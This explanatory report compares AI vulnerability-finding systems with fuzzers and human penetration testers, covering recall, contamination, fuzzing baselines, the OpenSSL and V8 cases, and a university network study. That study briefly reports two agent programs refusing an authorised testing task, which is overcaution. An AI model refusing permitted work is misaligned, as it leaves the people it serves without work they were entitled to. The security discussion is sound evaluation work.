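The table gives each system's recall on its listed flaws, with Wilson intervals. The Code-Augur rows come from the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

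| Flaw set | System | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 C and C++ flaws from the 2025 final | FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 | 90% | 77–96% |
| Same 40 | Claude Code | 26 | 65% | 50–78% |
| 39 competition flaws, full scans only | Code-Augur | 33 | 85% | 70–93% |
| Same 39 | Claude Code | 32 | 82% | 67–91% |
| 24 flaws disclosed February–April 2026 | Code-Augur | 8 | 33% | 18–53% |
| Same 24 | Claude Code | 10 | 42% | 24–61% |
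| 54 Java flaws | Gondar | 41 | 76% | 63–85% |
| Same 54 | Jazzer | 8 | 15% | 8–27% |

### Flaws a model may have read about

Contamination, meaning that the model had seen the older flaws in training, does not seem to explain Code-Augur's fall from 85% to 33%. Luo and colleagues chose recent flaws to reduce that risk, but most of the competition's challenges became public only in May 2026, after Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out. The exception was the web server nginx, which the organisers had used as a demonstration. Code-Augur found 10 of the 14 nginx flaws and 23 of the other 25, whereas contamination would have produced a higher rate on nginx.

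More likely, the recent flaws were harder to find. They are in programs that OSS-Fuzz tests continuously, so fuzzing had already missed them. The result also depends on which flaws are listed. Of the 24 flaws, 11 were in gpsd, and Code-Augur found only two of those while reporting 37 others across the four versions tested (some may be repeats). A system can therefore find many flaws in a four-hour run but few of the listed ones. A buyer who already runs fuzzers should give more weight to the 33% than to the 85%, since the buyer's remaining flaws have also survived testing.

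Contamination is still a serious risk for past flaws. Fleischer and colleagues list the training cutoff of each model whose maker discloses it, and all of these dates fall before the release of their set of flaws. Those models cannot have read the set itself, but they may have read the advisories and fixes for the 19 past CVEs in it. Team Atlanta is preparing controlled access to the set, which should keep it out of future training data for a while.

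A tester can check whether the model remembers past flaws from its training data by comparing the share it finds among flaws published before and after that data ends, allowing for differences in difficulty. Cutting the agent off from the internet and deleting the project's later history from the test copy also helps, because otherwise the agent could look up the repair.

### Hints and giveaways

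Recall also rises when the test narrows the search in advance. Sheng and colleagues gave FuzzingBrain V2 and Claude Code the correct harness and sanitizer for each flaw, whereas the competition's teams had to try every combination. FuzzingBrain V2's 36 flaws and Team Atlanta's 29 are therefore not directly comparable. Half of the 40 challenges were also delta scans, in which the tool is given the code change that contains the flaw. FuzzingBrain V2's fuzzers found six such flaws in Wireshark within 23 seconds each. The full scans are more relevant to a company that wants its whole codebase searched, although FuzzingBrain V2 found 18 of 20 flaws in each kind of scan.

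Gondar's user has to name the type of flaw to look for. Fleischer and colleagues also tested a plain agent that received the exact location of the dangerous code, and it triggered 16 of the 54 flaws. They conclude that Gondar's division of work matters more than the power of the model. That may be right, but Gondar used about $2,950 of model time and the plain agent, with the same model, used about $19. Spending could therefore explain much of the difference in results.

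Planted flaws can also look planted. One from the 2024 semifinal is in Jenkins, a tool that builds and tests software, and lets a visitor run commands on the server if the request includes a header named "x-evil-backdoor" with the right secret phrase. A language model reading the code would notice that name at once and could find the phrase in the source, while a fuzzer would have almost no chance of guessing the phrase. A flaw like this inflates the AI system's recall and its lead over the fuzzer, so whoever plants flaws should copy the style of the project's real past mistakes and have a colleague try to pick out the planted ones by eye.

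### Repeated attempts and false alarms

The outcome of a single run depends partly on chance. If one run has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one of five runs will find it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A vendor can report either figure for the same system, but reporting the higher one is honest only if the price covers all five runs. Fuzzers also vary between runs, so their tests need repeated trials too. Luo and colleagues ran each system four times with the cheaper DeepSeek model and reported the average, but Code-Augur's 33 out of 39 comes from a single run with Claude.

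Choosing the best result after the fact has a similar effect. Fleischer and colleagues tried seven models, and 41 is the highest score. The other two leading models triggered at least 37, so selection probably raised the score only a little, but it could raise it much more for a vendor who tries 30 configurations and publishes only the best.

Recall also doesn't count false alarms. A tool that flagged every line of the program would have perfect recall. The competition avoids this problem by accepting only inputs that trigger a real failure through a trusted harness, and the later tests on its challenges do the same. FuzzingBrain V2's agents raised 1,277 suspicions and found 36 flaws, and nobody had to read the unconfirmed suspicions. The same system would take much more human work on flaws that cause no crash, because a person has to judge each report. PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches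 security testing, describes an AI system that looks for flaws in live websites. About 80% of its raw findings were false, and adding a second agent to disprove them lowered the share to about 60%.

### A flaw that nobody had published

In 2026 Eddie Zhang tested several tools on phpIPAM, a web application for tracking network addresses. Zhang knew of a flaw in it that had no CVE, advisory, public fix or write-up at the time, so no model could have read about it. MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-12194, describes a flaw that lets a user with access to the program's API run any PHP file on the server. The API is off by default, and the record rates the flaw Low, 2.3 out of 10. The security firm Project Black reserved the identifier on 14 June and published it on 4 July. The record links to the original report, the firm's post on local AI for security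 work.

According to PentesterLab's summary, Semgrep, which scans source code for known patterns, missed the flaw. Strix, an AI agent that carries out penetration tests, missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Leading commercial models found it on some runs but not others. A model on local hardware found it every time, using 120 million tokens, because its simple software made it read the repository one file at a time. Almost every model spotted the flaw once it reached the right file, so the agents missed it mainly because they never opened that file.

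This test was about as clean as possible, but it covered only one flaw, far too few to estimate recall. PentesterLab gives no count of false alarms, and a reviewer that flagged every file as suspicious would also have found the flaw every time. The target is no longer clean, because a model trained after 4 July 2026, or one with internet access, may already have the answer.

A company with private code can build a larger test set that stays uncontaminated for longer. Over the years, its staff have fixed vulnerabilities that nobody outside the company heard about. An engineer can put about 40 of these back into a frozen copy of the code, check that each one still works, and run every candidate tool on that copy with the same budget. The vendor must not see the list of vulnerabilities, and its contract should forbid it to keep the code or train on it. Otherwise, the company can use the set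 for only one test.

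## Running a fair fuzzing baseline

The company with the private test set should run both its own fuzzers and the AI systems on it. How it runs the fuzzers will partly determine how much the AI systems seem to add. Vendors like to say that years of fuzzing missed a bug they found, but even when true, this can be weak evidence because a fuzzer can run for years without executing the flawed line.

### Four checks on a missed flaw

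When an AI system reports a valid flaw that the team's fuzzers never reported, the team has to rule out four mundane explanations before concluding that fuzzing would have missed it. The checks that take the least effort come first, and a later check is worth doing only if the earlier ones haven't explained why the fuzzers didn't report the flaw.

1. Did a harness reach the code? A coverage report lists every line that the fuzzer's saved inputs run. If the flawed function is missing from it, the fuzzer never had a chance, and a new harness might have been enough to find the flaw.
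2. Would a detector have caught that kind of error? An AI system's report usually includes an input that triggers the flaw. An engineer can feed that input to the harness with the sanitizers on. If the program crashes, the flaw passes this check and the first one together. If the flawed code runs and nothing happens, the fuzzer could have hit the flaw every night without anybody noticing.
3. Did the fuzzer start from sensible inputs? A fuzzer that starts from three ordinary photographs may never build the rare kind of image file that a decoder mishandles. The engineer can add normal files of the right kind, though not the AI system's own trigger, and run the fuzzer again.
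4. Did it have enough time? Answering this takes days of repeated runs, so it is worth doing only for flaws that pass the other three.

A flaw that fails a check may still be an added finding. The baseline is the testing the team would have done without the AI system, so if nobody was going to write the missing harness, the AI system did add the finding. But the team has also learned of a gap in its fuzzing, which it may be able to close for less than the AI system costs. The stronger claim, that fuzzing would have missed the flaw, requires the flaw to pass all four checks.

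### Repeated runs and honest counts

The fourth check poses the same problem as comparing one fuzzer with another, and researchers have documented many ways to get that comparison wrong. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers and found a problem in every evaluation. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time running AFL, a popular fuzzer, and AFLFast, an improved version of it, to test whether the usual shortcuts could produce a wrong answer.

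Shortcuts in an evaluation can distort the comparison between fuzzers. On `nm`, a utility that lists the names in a compiled program, one run of the fuzzer AFL produced just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast, so a comparison of those single runs would have favored the wrong fuzzer. Nearly three fifths of the 32 papers reviewed seem to have relied on single runs. Short runs can also exaggerate a difference. On `gif2png`, an image converter, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours and AFLFast nearly 40, but after 24 hours the totals were 39 and 52. Results also depend on the starting input. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes in `nm` when it started from an empty file, but when both fuzzers started from a small real file, AFLFast found only 24 and AFL found 23.

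Klees and colleagues recommend runs of at least 24 hours, many repetitions and a statistical test such as the Mann-Whitney U test. This test compares every run of one tool with every run of the other and counts how often the first tool wins. It then calculates how often randomly shuffling the results between the tools would give a count at least as lopsided. With three runs per tool, there are 20 ways to divide the six results between the tools, and in two of them one tool wins every comparison. If the tools performed equally well, one would still win every comparison 10% of the time, so a vendor who ran each tool three times cannot have a significant result by the usual 5% standard. The chance of a clean sweep by luck falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%, with four runs each, and to under 1% with five.

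Researchers have been slow to follow this advice. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that the number of repetitions ranged from three to 20 and that authors often skipped the statistical test. Ninety-one of the papers used no standard benchmark, and 26 used LAVA-M, whose planted flaws had by then become too easy to find. They also tried to reproduce the claims of eight papers and could not fully support them. Eight is too few to give a failure rate for the field, but a buyer shouldn't treat a published claim of beating AFL as settled. The review also found that some authors had requested and received CVEs of questionable quality, so a CVE doesn't prove that a finding matters.

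The comparison also needs a fair way to count flaws. A fuzzer saves every input that crashes the program, and thousands of inputs can crash it for the same reason. AFL treats a crash as unique if it took a new path through the code. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 of these crashes in `cxxfilt`, a tool that decodes names from C++ programs, then applied the project's later repairs and found that nine repairs stopped them all. Grouping crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them worked better, but still split each flaw into about 46 groups on average. It also hid flaws, because about 16% of the groups for one flaw contained crashes from another.

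Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, began with 341,595 crash reports. Software sorted them into 409 groups, which two engineers reduced by hand to 235 distinct bugs, so even the good automatic method overstated the total by three quarters. A team can avoid this problem by counting repairs for both the fuzzer and the AI system. Otherwise, a fuzzer with 400 crashes may appear to have found far more than an AI system with 12 reports when both found the same dozen flaws.

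Böhme and colleagues recommend a minimum of ten real programs, ten runs of each and 12 hours per run, and preferably double all three. They also advise developing a tool on one set of programs and testing it on another, because a tool will do well on the programs it was tuned on. This applies equally to AI systems whose makers have spent months adjusting prompts.

Google built FuzzBench, a testing platform with a fixed set of programs, so that researchers could compare fuzzers under the same conditions. Its developers advise against starting from saturated seeds, a pool of inputs that earlier fuzzing has already pushed about as far as it will go. Fuzzers barely improve on such a pool, so the results show little difference between them. A team buying an AI system, by contrast, wants to know what the system adds to its present fuzzing, so the fuzzer should start from everything that earlier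 runs have saved. Starting from an empty folder would discard years of work and make the AI system look better than it is. New harnesses have no saved inputs, so the team should collect ordinary sample files for them before timing begins.

No fuzzer is best everywhere, though the choice of fuzzer matters less than it may seem. *Fuzzing: On Benchmarking Outcome as a Function of Benchmark Properties* (2022) reports that the ranking of fuzzers changes with the size of the programs and with the number and size of the starting inputs. Running two or three well-known fuzzers on the team's own code is safer than choosing the one that ranked first in someone else's benchmark.

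### Coverage as a stand-in for flaws

Most fuzzing runs on mature software find no flaws, so teams compare fuzzers by code coverage instead. Coverage is commonly the number of branches (points where a program takes one path or another) that the inputs reach. This seems a reasonable substitute for counting flaws, because a fuzzer cannot find a flaw in code it never runs.

Böhme and colleagues tested code coverage as a substitute for counting bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, repeating each combination 20 times for 23 hours. As a fuzzer covered more code, it found more bugs, and the correlation was very strong. But ranking the ten fuzzers by coverage and by bugs found gave orders that agreed only moderately. The agreement was 0.38 after an hour and 0.49 after a day, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures,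 the one that covered more code found fewer bugs in 10% to 15% of the programs.

The two results are compatible. Fuzzers that cover more code tend to find more bugs, but the fuzzer with the most coverage may not find the most, because it can reach a line without running it with the values that make it fail. FFmpeg's slice flaw remained for years in code that runs for any normal video.

Part of the disagreement comes from the bug counts. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the programs in the FuzzBench data into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and checked whether the two rankings matched. Rankings by coverage agreed at 0.84, while rankings by bugs agreed at 0.37. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better (0.63) than the bug counts did. On Magma, a benchmark designed for comparing fuzzers by the bugs they find, bug rankings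 agreed at 0.60, and coverage predicted them about equally well. With a single FuzzBench program in each half, bug rankings had almost no relation to each other (0.07). A team that tries two tools on one product will therefore learn almost nothing about which would find more bugs in other products.

These studies compare fuzzers with other fuzzers. Coverage is a much worse way to compare a fuzzer with an AI system, since a model can find a flaw by reading a function without running it. When measuring what AI adds, coverage is most useful in the first check, where it can prove that a fuzzer never ran the flawed code, though high coverage doesn't prove that the fuzzer tested the code well.

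### The chance that the next input shows something new

A team also needs to know when to stop the fuzzer. The time since it last found something is a poor guide, though it is the usual one. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", takes a better one from ecology. This is the discovery probability, the chance that the next input causes a behaviour not seen before. A biologist who nets insects in a rainforest similarly wants to know the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet in the collection. In fuzzing, each input is an insect, and its species is the behaviour it causes, such as the path it takes through the program and whether it crashes.

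The Good-Turing estimate of it needs two numbers: the count of behaviours seen exactly once, f₁, and the count of inputs tried, n.

discovery probability ≈ f₁ / n

If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and five behaviours have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input triggers a new behaviour is 5 in a million. The fuzzer should therefore need about 200,000 more inputs to trigger one, which takes a little over three minutes at a thousand inputs a second.

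The formula can be justified by imagining that one of the million inputs, picked at random, came last. It would have been a discovery only if its behaviour appeared exactly once among the million. Five of the inputs meet that condition, so the chance that the last one was a discovery is 5 in a million, and the next input should have nearly the same chance.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. AFL displays the time since it last found a new path, which was misleading at both 12 and 24 hours. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. That gives an estimated 7 in a million chance that the next input takes a new path, or one new path every 96 seconds. But the display showed that the last new path had come 18 minutes earlier, so an engineer might reasonably have given up. After 24 hours and 124.8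 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. The display showed a new path 31 seconds earlier, which would have encouraged the engineer to continue.

If nothing has crashed so far, the estimated chance that the next input shows new behaviour is also an upper limit on the chance that it crashes, because a first crash would be a new behaviour. In the example, that limit is about 5 in a million.

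This limit applies to a single input, and fuzzers try a great many. Böhme gives the example of a client who demands a limit of 1 in 100 million, and at a thousand inputs a second, a fuzzer at that limit could still find something new roughly every 28 hours. The limit also describes only inputs that the fuzzer generates at random, whereas an attacker who has read the code can go directly to an input that the fuzzer would produce once in a thousand years.

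The limit also doesn't cover anything outside the fuzzer's reach. AFL can generate only the inputs that its seeds and mutations allow, and it can test only the code that the harness exposes. Böhme notes that the assurance, as with any clean fuzzing run, covers only flaws that a detector can recognise, so a fuzzer's discovery probability can be nearly zero even when the program is missing many login checks. The estimate is therefore a good measure of whether one fuzzing set-up is exhausted, but not of whether the software is safe.

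Coverage-guided fuzzers also break the assumption that any input could have come last. That assumption holds only if the order doesn't matter, as when a biologist sets identical traps every night, but these fuzzers change how they generate inputs as they run. Once one mutated input gets past a check, behaviours that had been almost impossible become common. An estimate drawn from the earlier inputs can therefore be much too low just before a breakthrough. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the statements. Related methods forecast 71.7% coverage after another five minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

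Most of the forecasts were much closer than that, and the errors tended to shrink as the run went on, but they could still be large after a day. At 24 hours, the method used the paths seen once and twice to estimate that AFL had found 97.9% of all the paths it could ever find, leaving about 110. AFL found about 300 more in the next six days. A team should probably keep fuzzing when the estimate of remaining paths is high, but treat a low estimate as only a weak reason to stop.

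### Running the fuzzer longer

If a vendor's AI system cost $50,000, it seems fair to compare its findings with what the fuzzers would have found with another $50,000 of machine time, which is usually not much. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time on nearly 300 open-source programs. With a fixed time limit, each additional flaw required a multiple of the machines needed for the previous one. Doubling the machines did, however, find the same flaws in half the time.

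Suppose a program has five flaws, and a random input has a 1 in a million chance of triggering the first, 1 in 10 million for the second, and so on down to 1 in 10 billion. At a thousand inputs a second, the average times to find them are about 17 minutes, 3 hours, 28 hours, 12 days and 116 days. Each flaw takes ten times as long to find as the one before because the fuzzer finds the easy flaws first, not because it has got worse.

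Under this pattern, each doubling of the total running time adds the same number of flaws. Suppose a team has fuzzed unchanged code with the same set-up for a year and found four flaws in the second six months. Finding another four would take the whole of the next year, and one more month would add about half a flaw.

Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example based on Google, which was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. In it, those machines stop finding flaws, so Google uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical flaws and fixes them. By Böhme and Falk's rule, an attacker who then used 100 times as many again, or 250 million machines, would find at most five more.

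The evidence for the rule is stronger for coverage than for flaws. Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by compressing the timings in records of ordinary runs, as if more machines had done the same work with no loss in coordination. Their curves for flaws cover 25 programs but only a handful of flaws, in simulated runs of one and eight minutes. Extending those curves to years of fuzzing is a guess, though Gondar's comparison with Jazzer gives some support, since about 34 times the processor time triggered no extra flaws.

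Running the same fuzzer longer is a weak baseline because each new flaw takes more fuzzing to find than the last. This holds only while the set-up stays the same. A new harness, better seeds or a new detector exposes more flaws that are easy to find.

Adding machines can make fuzzers find the same flaws sooner, which weakens the case for AI vendors who advertise speed. If an AI system finds a flaw in one day that the team's fuzzers would find in eight, running eight times as many machines could close the gap with roughly the same total machine time. Paying for AI to find flaws that a fuzzer would find soon anyway is worthwhile only if it costs less than renting the machines.

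### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

The most famous case of AI beating fuzzers is OpenSSL, the encryption library used by much of the web. On 27 January 2026 the project announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all found by AISLE's system. Together with three from the previous autumn, this meant AISLE had found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reprints an account in which AISLE stresses that three of the flaws dated from between 1998 and 2000 and that the code had been through millions of processor-hours of fuzzing.

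AISLE's twelve OpenSSL flaws are very strong evidence of added findings. OpenSSL's real baseline included fuzzers, audits and many outside researchers, which together produced one CVE in all of 2025, although some of them might have found AISLE's flaws later. At least one of the twelve, CVE-2025-15467, was serious. It lets a malformed message write past the end of a buffer. OpenSSL rated it High, and the US standards institute NIST scored it 9.8 out of 10.

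The case is weaker as evidence that fuzzing would have missed the flaws. Millions of processor-hours is a total for the whole library and doesn't show how much time, if any, the fuzzers spent on the flawed functions. In 2024, harnesses that Google generated with a language model exposed an old OpenSSL flaw that its existing harnesses could not, so fuzzing coverage of the library did have gaps. The age of the flaws also overstates how long they survived fuzzing. Google's continuous fuzzing of open-source projects began only in December 2016, so a flaw from 1998 had faced about nine years of it, not 27.

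The detector is less of a problem for CVE-2025-15467, since AddressSanitizer catches this kind of write. If a harness had run that code with a suitable message, the fuzzer would have reported the flaw. The harnesses must have missed the code, the starting inputs must have been unsuitable, or the fuzzers must have had too little time. The published account doesn't show which. An engineer could find out by feeding each of the twelve triggers to the existing harnesses, using the version of OpenSSL from before the repairs. Flaws that crash a harness were within the fuzzers' reach, and the AI system found them first by searching better. For flaws that no existing harness can reach, the fair comparison is with a person or model writing the harness.

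### AFuzz and the V8 engine

V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, is a harder test because Google continuously fuzzes it with fuzzers that generate JavaScript. In *Agentic Fuzzing*, Junyoung Park and Insu Yun ran their system, AFuzz, on V8 for about a month in early 2026. Despite the name, AFuzz is closer to an automated auditor than to a fuzzer. It reads the report of a past bug, identifies the underlying mistake, looks for the same mistake elsewhere and writes a program to demonstrate each suspected bug.

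It found 40 bugs, 37 of them new. By the time of writing, Google had fixed 28 of the new ones, confirmed two more and still had seven to review. Four earned rewards totalling $35,000, so most of the rest are probably ordinary bugs or minor flaws.

One of the four, CVE-2026-2649, is a good example of a flaw that passes the checks. When V8 compiles a program, it stores a certain count in 16 bits, which can hold nothing above 65,535. AFuzz triggered the flaw with two branch tables, lists of places to jump to, each with 33,000 entries pointing to the same place. The total of 66,000 wrapped round to a small number, which the compiler then used. Fuzzers can easily run this code, and test builds of V8 contain an assertion that reveals the error by stopping the program when the count is too large. The hard part was building two very large tables that meet at one point, which random changes are very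 unlikely to do. AFuzz got the idea from an older bug in a different compiler, where a function with too many variables overflowed a similar 16-bit count. Park and Yun argue that giving a fuzzer the older trigger would not have helped, because the two triggers are written in different languages and look nothing alike. That is plausible, though they give no result for a fuzzer that started from the old triggers.

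Many of the others fail an earlier check. Four are labeled "spec violation", meaning V8 gave an answer that JavaScript's rules don't allow. A fuzzer that only detects crashes will miss these, although one that compares V8 with another engine might find them. At least five are in code for less common processors such as RISC-V, which a fuzzer running only the ordinary PC version never executes. Six need an experimental setting that is off by default. Google's fuzzers may or may not have tested those configurations. It is fair to conclude that nobody had looked properly for these bugs, which is useful to know but different from beating a fuzzer that had looked.

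The comparison that Park and Yun ran themselves is weak. They ran one fuzzer, Fuzzilli, once for 72 hours. It found no bugs and covered 17.85% of the code. One run allows no statistical test, and the low coverage means that the fuzzer had not touched most of V8. Google's own fuzzing is a much better baseline, and here there is direct evidence of overlap: V8's fuzzers had found one of the three duplicates a day before AFuzz reported it. (A V8 developer thanked them anyway, because the fuzzer had given no explanation of the crash.)

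The rule about repeated runs applies to AI systems too, and here Park and Yun did better. They took 21 bugs that AFuzz had found in their tests and ran the system five more times on the past bug that had led to each. Its best configuration found 15 of the 21 again at least once, but only 32 of the 105 attempts succeeded, so a single attempt had about a 30% chance of repeating a success. The chance is probably lower for bugs AFuzz has never found. The ranking of AFuzz's versions also changed with the budget. With 100 past bugs to work from, the full four-agent version found nine bugs for $2,846, and a simpler one-agent version found eight for $1,189. With $1,000 each, the simple version found eight and the full version three. Park and Yun ran each version only once under each budget, so the order could easily change in a second trial.

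A fair test on V8 would run AFuzz and Google's own fuzzers on the same frozen version for a month, with the same budget, and repeat the runs several times. Both would also have to cover the unusual processors and settings. Nobody has published such a test. At these prices an academic group could hardly afford one, but Google could.

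## Comparing AI with human auditors and penetration testers

Human testers are a less stable baseline than fuzzers. Two competent testers who each spend a week on the same system can find mostly different vulnerabilities, so an AI system may do better than one and worse than the other. Researchers had this problem long before AI agents, when they compared people with older tools.

### People against older tools

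*Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) compares two ways of finding flaws in nine versions of the same small website, each built in 30 hours by a professional team for a programming contest. Finifter spent about 26 hours reading the source code and built an attack to confirm each suspected flaw. An automated tool, Burp Suite, then attacked the running sites without access to the code. The review found 71 flaws and the tool found 39. Together they found 91 distinct flaws, 19 of which both found.

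The tool therefore found 20 flaws that the review had missed, at little extra cost. The reviewer had overlooked eight of them despite spotting similar flaws in the same site. Another eight were in framework code, the ready-made components that the teams had built on, which the review did not cover. Only the last four were of a kind the reviewer may not have known how to find.

The 19 shared flaws make the two methods look more alike than they were. Eighteen were on a single site with no protection against cross-site scripting, a kind of flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. On the other eight sites, the methods found 58 flaws between them, and only one was found by both.

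In *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011), Austin compared four methods of finding security flaws in two medical records systems: static analysis, in which a program scans source code for suspicious patterns; automated attack tools; manual attacks that followed a written plan; and manual attacks without a plan. Almost no flaw was found by more than one method. Planned manual attacks found the most design flaws, and static analysis found the most coding mistakes. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, which added a third system, reports the same pattern.

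Elder and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, which is several times larger than any of the earlier systems:

| Method | Flaws found | Flaws only this method found | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 | 1.17 |
| Attacks by hand, no plan | 185 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Attacks by hand, written plan | 37 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 13 | 0.55 |

The exact counts are uncertain, since the paper's text gives 229 for manual attacks without a plan. But the static analysers found only one flaw that any of the other three methods also found, and no plausible correction to the counts would make that overlap large.

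Part of the gap comes from the way the researchers counted. Of the 823 static-analysis flaws, 220 were functions that failed to specify which types of web request they accept. A penetration tester who noticed the pattern would probably report it once. Counting repairs, as with fuzzer crashes, could still give 220, because the developers might have to edit every function. Anyone comparing people with tools needs to decide how to count repeated mistakes before the test starts.

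People who use the same method also get different results. When researchers hired 30 developers to review one small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, nobody found all seven. The more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. So if a company compares an AI system with a single auditor, the result depends partly on which auditor it chose.

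### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI agents on the same live system, the computer science networks of a large university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which could be reached only through the university's VPN. All participants started with an ordinary student's access. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and had four days to do about ten hours of work.

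The researchers also built an agent called ARTEMIS. A supervising model writes a to-do list, scans the network and starts a sub-agent for each promising lead, with as many as eight running at once. A separate module then checks that each finding is in scope, new and reproducible. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other switched among several companies' models for the supervisor and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours count in the comparison.

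Each tester's score is a sum over that tester's valid findings:

score = Σ (D + E + W)

D is how hard the flaw is to detect and E is how hard it is to exploit, each on a scale from 1 to 10. W is the severity weight: 8 for Critical, 5 for High, 3 for Medium, 2 for Low and 1 for Informational. If the tester confirmed the flaw without exploiting it, −0.2E replaces E. The table shows some of the results.

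| Tester | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Person 2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Person 4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Person 7 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

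The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS made 11 submissions, nine of them valid (82%), and came second, ahead of nine of the ten people. The GPT-5 version also made 11 submissions, but only six were valid, and it came seventh.

The formula gives more points for difficulty, which is an odd way to measure a flaw's importance to a client, because an easy flaw is easy for criminals to exploit too. It can also score a confirmed Critical flaw below an exploited Low one. ARTEMIS reported a way to plant false records in the department's DNS servers, rated Critical, with D = 2 and E = 8. A tester gets 18 points for exploiting it but only 8.4 for confirming it. Exploiting an open control unit for light bulbs, rated Low, with D and E both 4, gets 10.

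Even so, the agent's strong result doesn't depend on the formula. The mixed-model version still ranks second by severity points alone, and third by complexity points or by number of valid findings. Person 1's rank depends on the formula much more, dropping from first to fourth on severity alone. The agents do benefit because the formula doesn't penalize false reports. Eight of the ten people submitted only valid findings.

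GPT-5 did much worse in other agent programs than in ARTEMIS. In Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, it found four valid flaws, and Codex marked the task complete in under 20 minutes. Two other agent programs refused the task and a third stalled while surveying the network, so none of the three found any flaws. Benchmark scores would not have predicted these differences. On Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a simpler agent program, and Lin and colleagues attributed the gap to chance. On the live network, its score in ARTEMIS was more than twice its score in CyAgent.

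### What each side missed

Eight of the ten human testers found that anybody could take control of certain Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer from a web browser. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and handled graphical pages badly. It looked up known problems with TinyPilot, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. Its reliance on text also led to false reports. For example, it claimed that default passwords had worked on one system because the server answered "200 OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

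The text interface also helped ARTEMIS break into an older Dell remote-management server. Six people broke into a similar server with a modern web page, but none of them got into the older one, because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers would not open the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in using a command-line tool that can ignore encryption warnings.

ARTEMIS also followed up on leads more thoroughly. Person 2 noted an open directory server early on, meant to come back to it and never did, whereas ARTEMIS sent a sub-agent to investigate each lead as it appeared. But the best human testers used a first break-in to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to file its report and move on to the next machine.

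Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, at five levels of detail, with up to two hours per attempt. It found every flaw at least once but succeeded in only eight of the 20 attempts. When told only which machine to look at, it found one of the four flaws. The researchers conclude that it had trouble recognising flaws, not exploiting them. The results fit that conclusion, although one attempt per flaw at each level is thin evidence.

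### What the agent added to ten people

Together, the human testers found 49 distinct valid flaws. Their individual lists contain 69 valid findings in total, so there was little overlap. Matching the published findings by title suggests that about 41 of the 49 were on only one person's list. The two strongest testers account for about half of those 41, and two others found no flaws that their colleagues missed.

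An average tester therefore contributed about four flaws that the other nine missed. Four of the mixed-model ARTEMIS's nine valid findings seem to match nothing on the ten testers' lists: the DNS flaw, the light-bulb controller, a room-monitoring system open to anyone, and file servers that were distributing malware. The old Dell server may be a fifth. Matching findings by title is crude, but the agent seems to have added roughly as much as one more average tester would have. For a buyer, this estimate is more useful than the agent's second-place ranking, though less flattering to the agent.

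ARTEMIS may still be cheaper than hiring a professional. The study's abstract lists ARTEMIS at $18 an hour and a professional at $60, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, or about $590 for its ten hours. The $60 is based on the average salary of an American penetration tester, which is less than a client normally pays. The $2,000 each participant received for about ten hours is probably closer to a real fee. The agent's cost leaves out the person who watched it throughout, ready to stop it if it did something dangerous.

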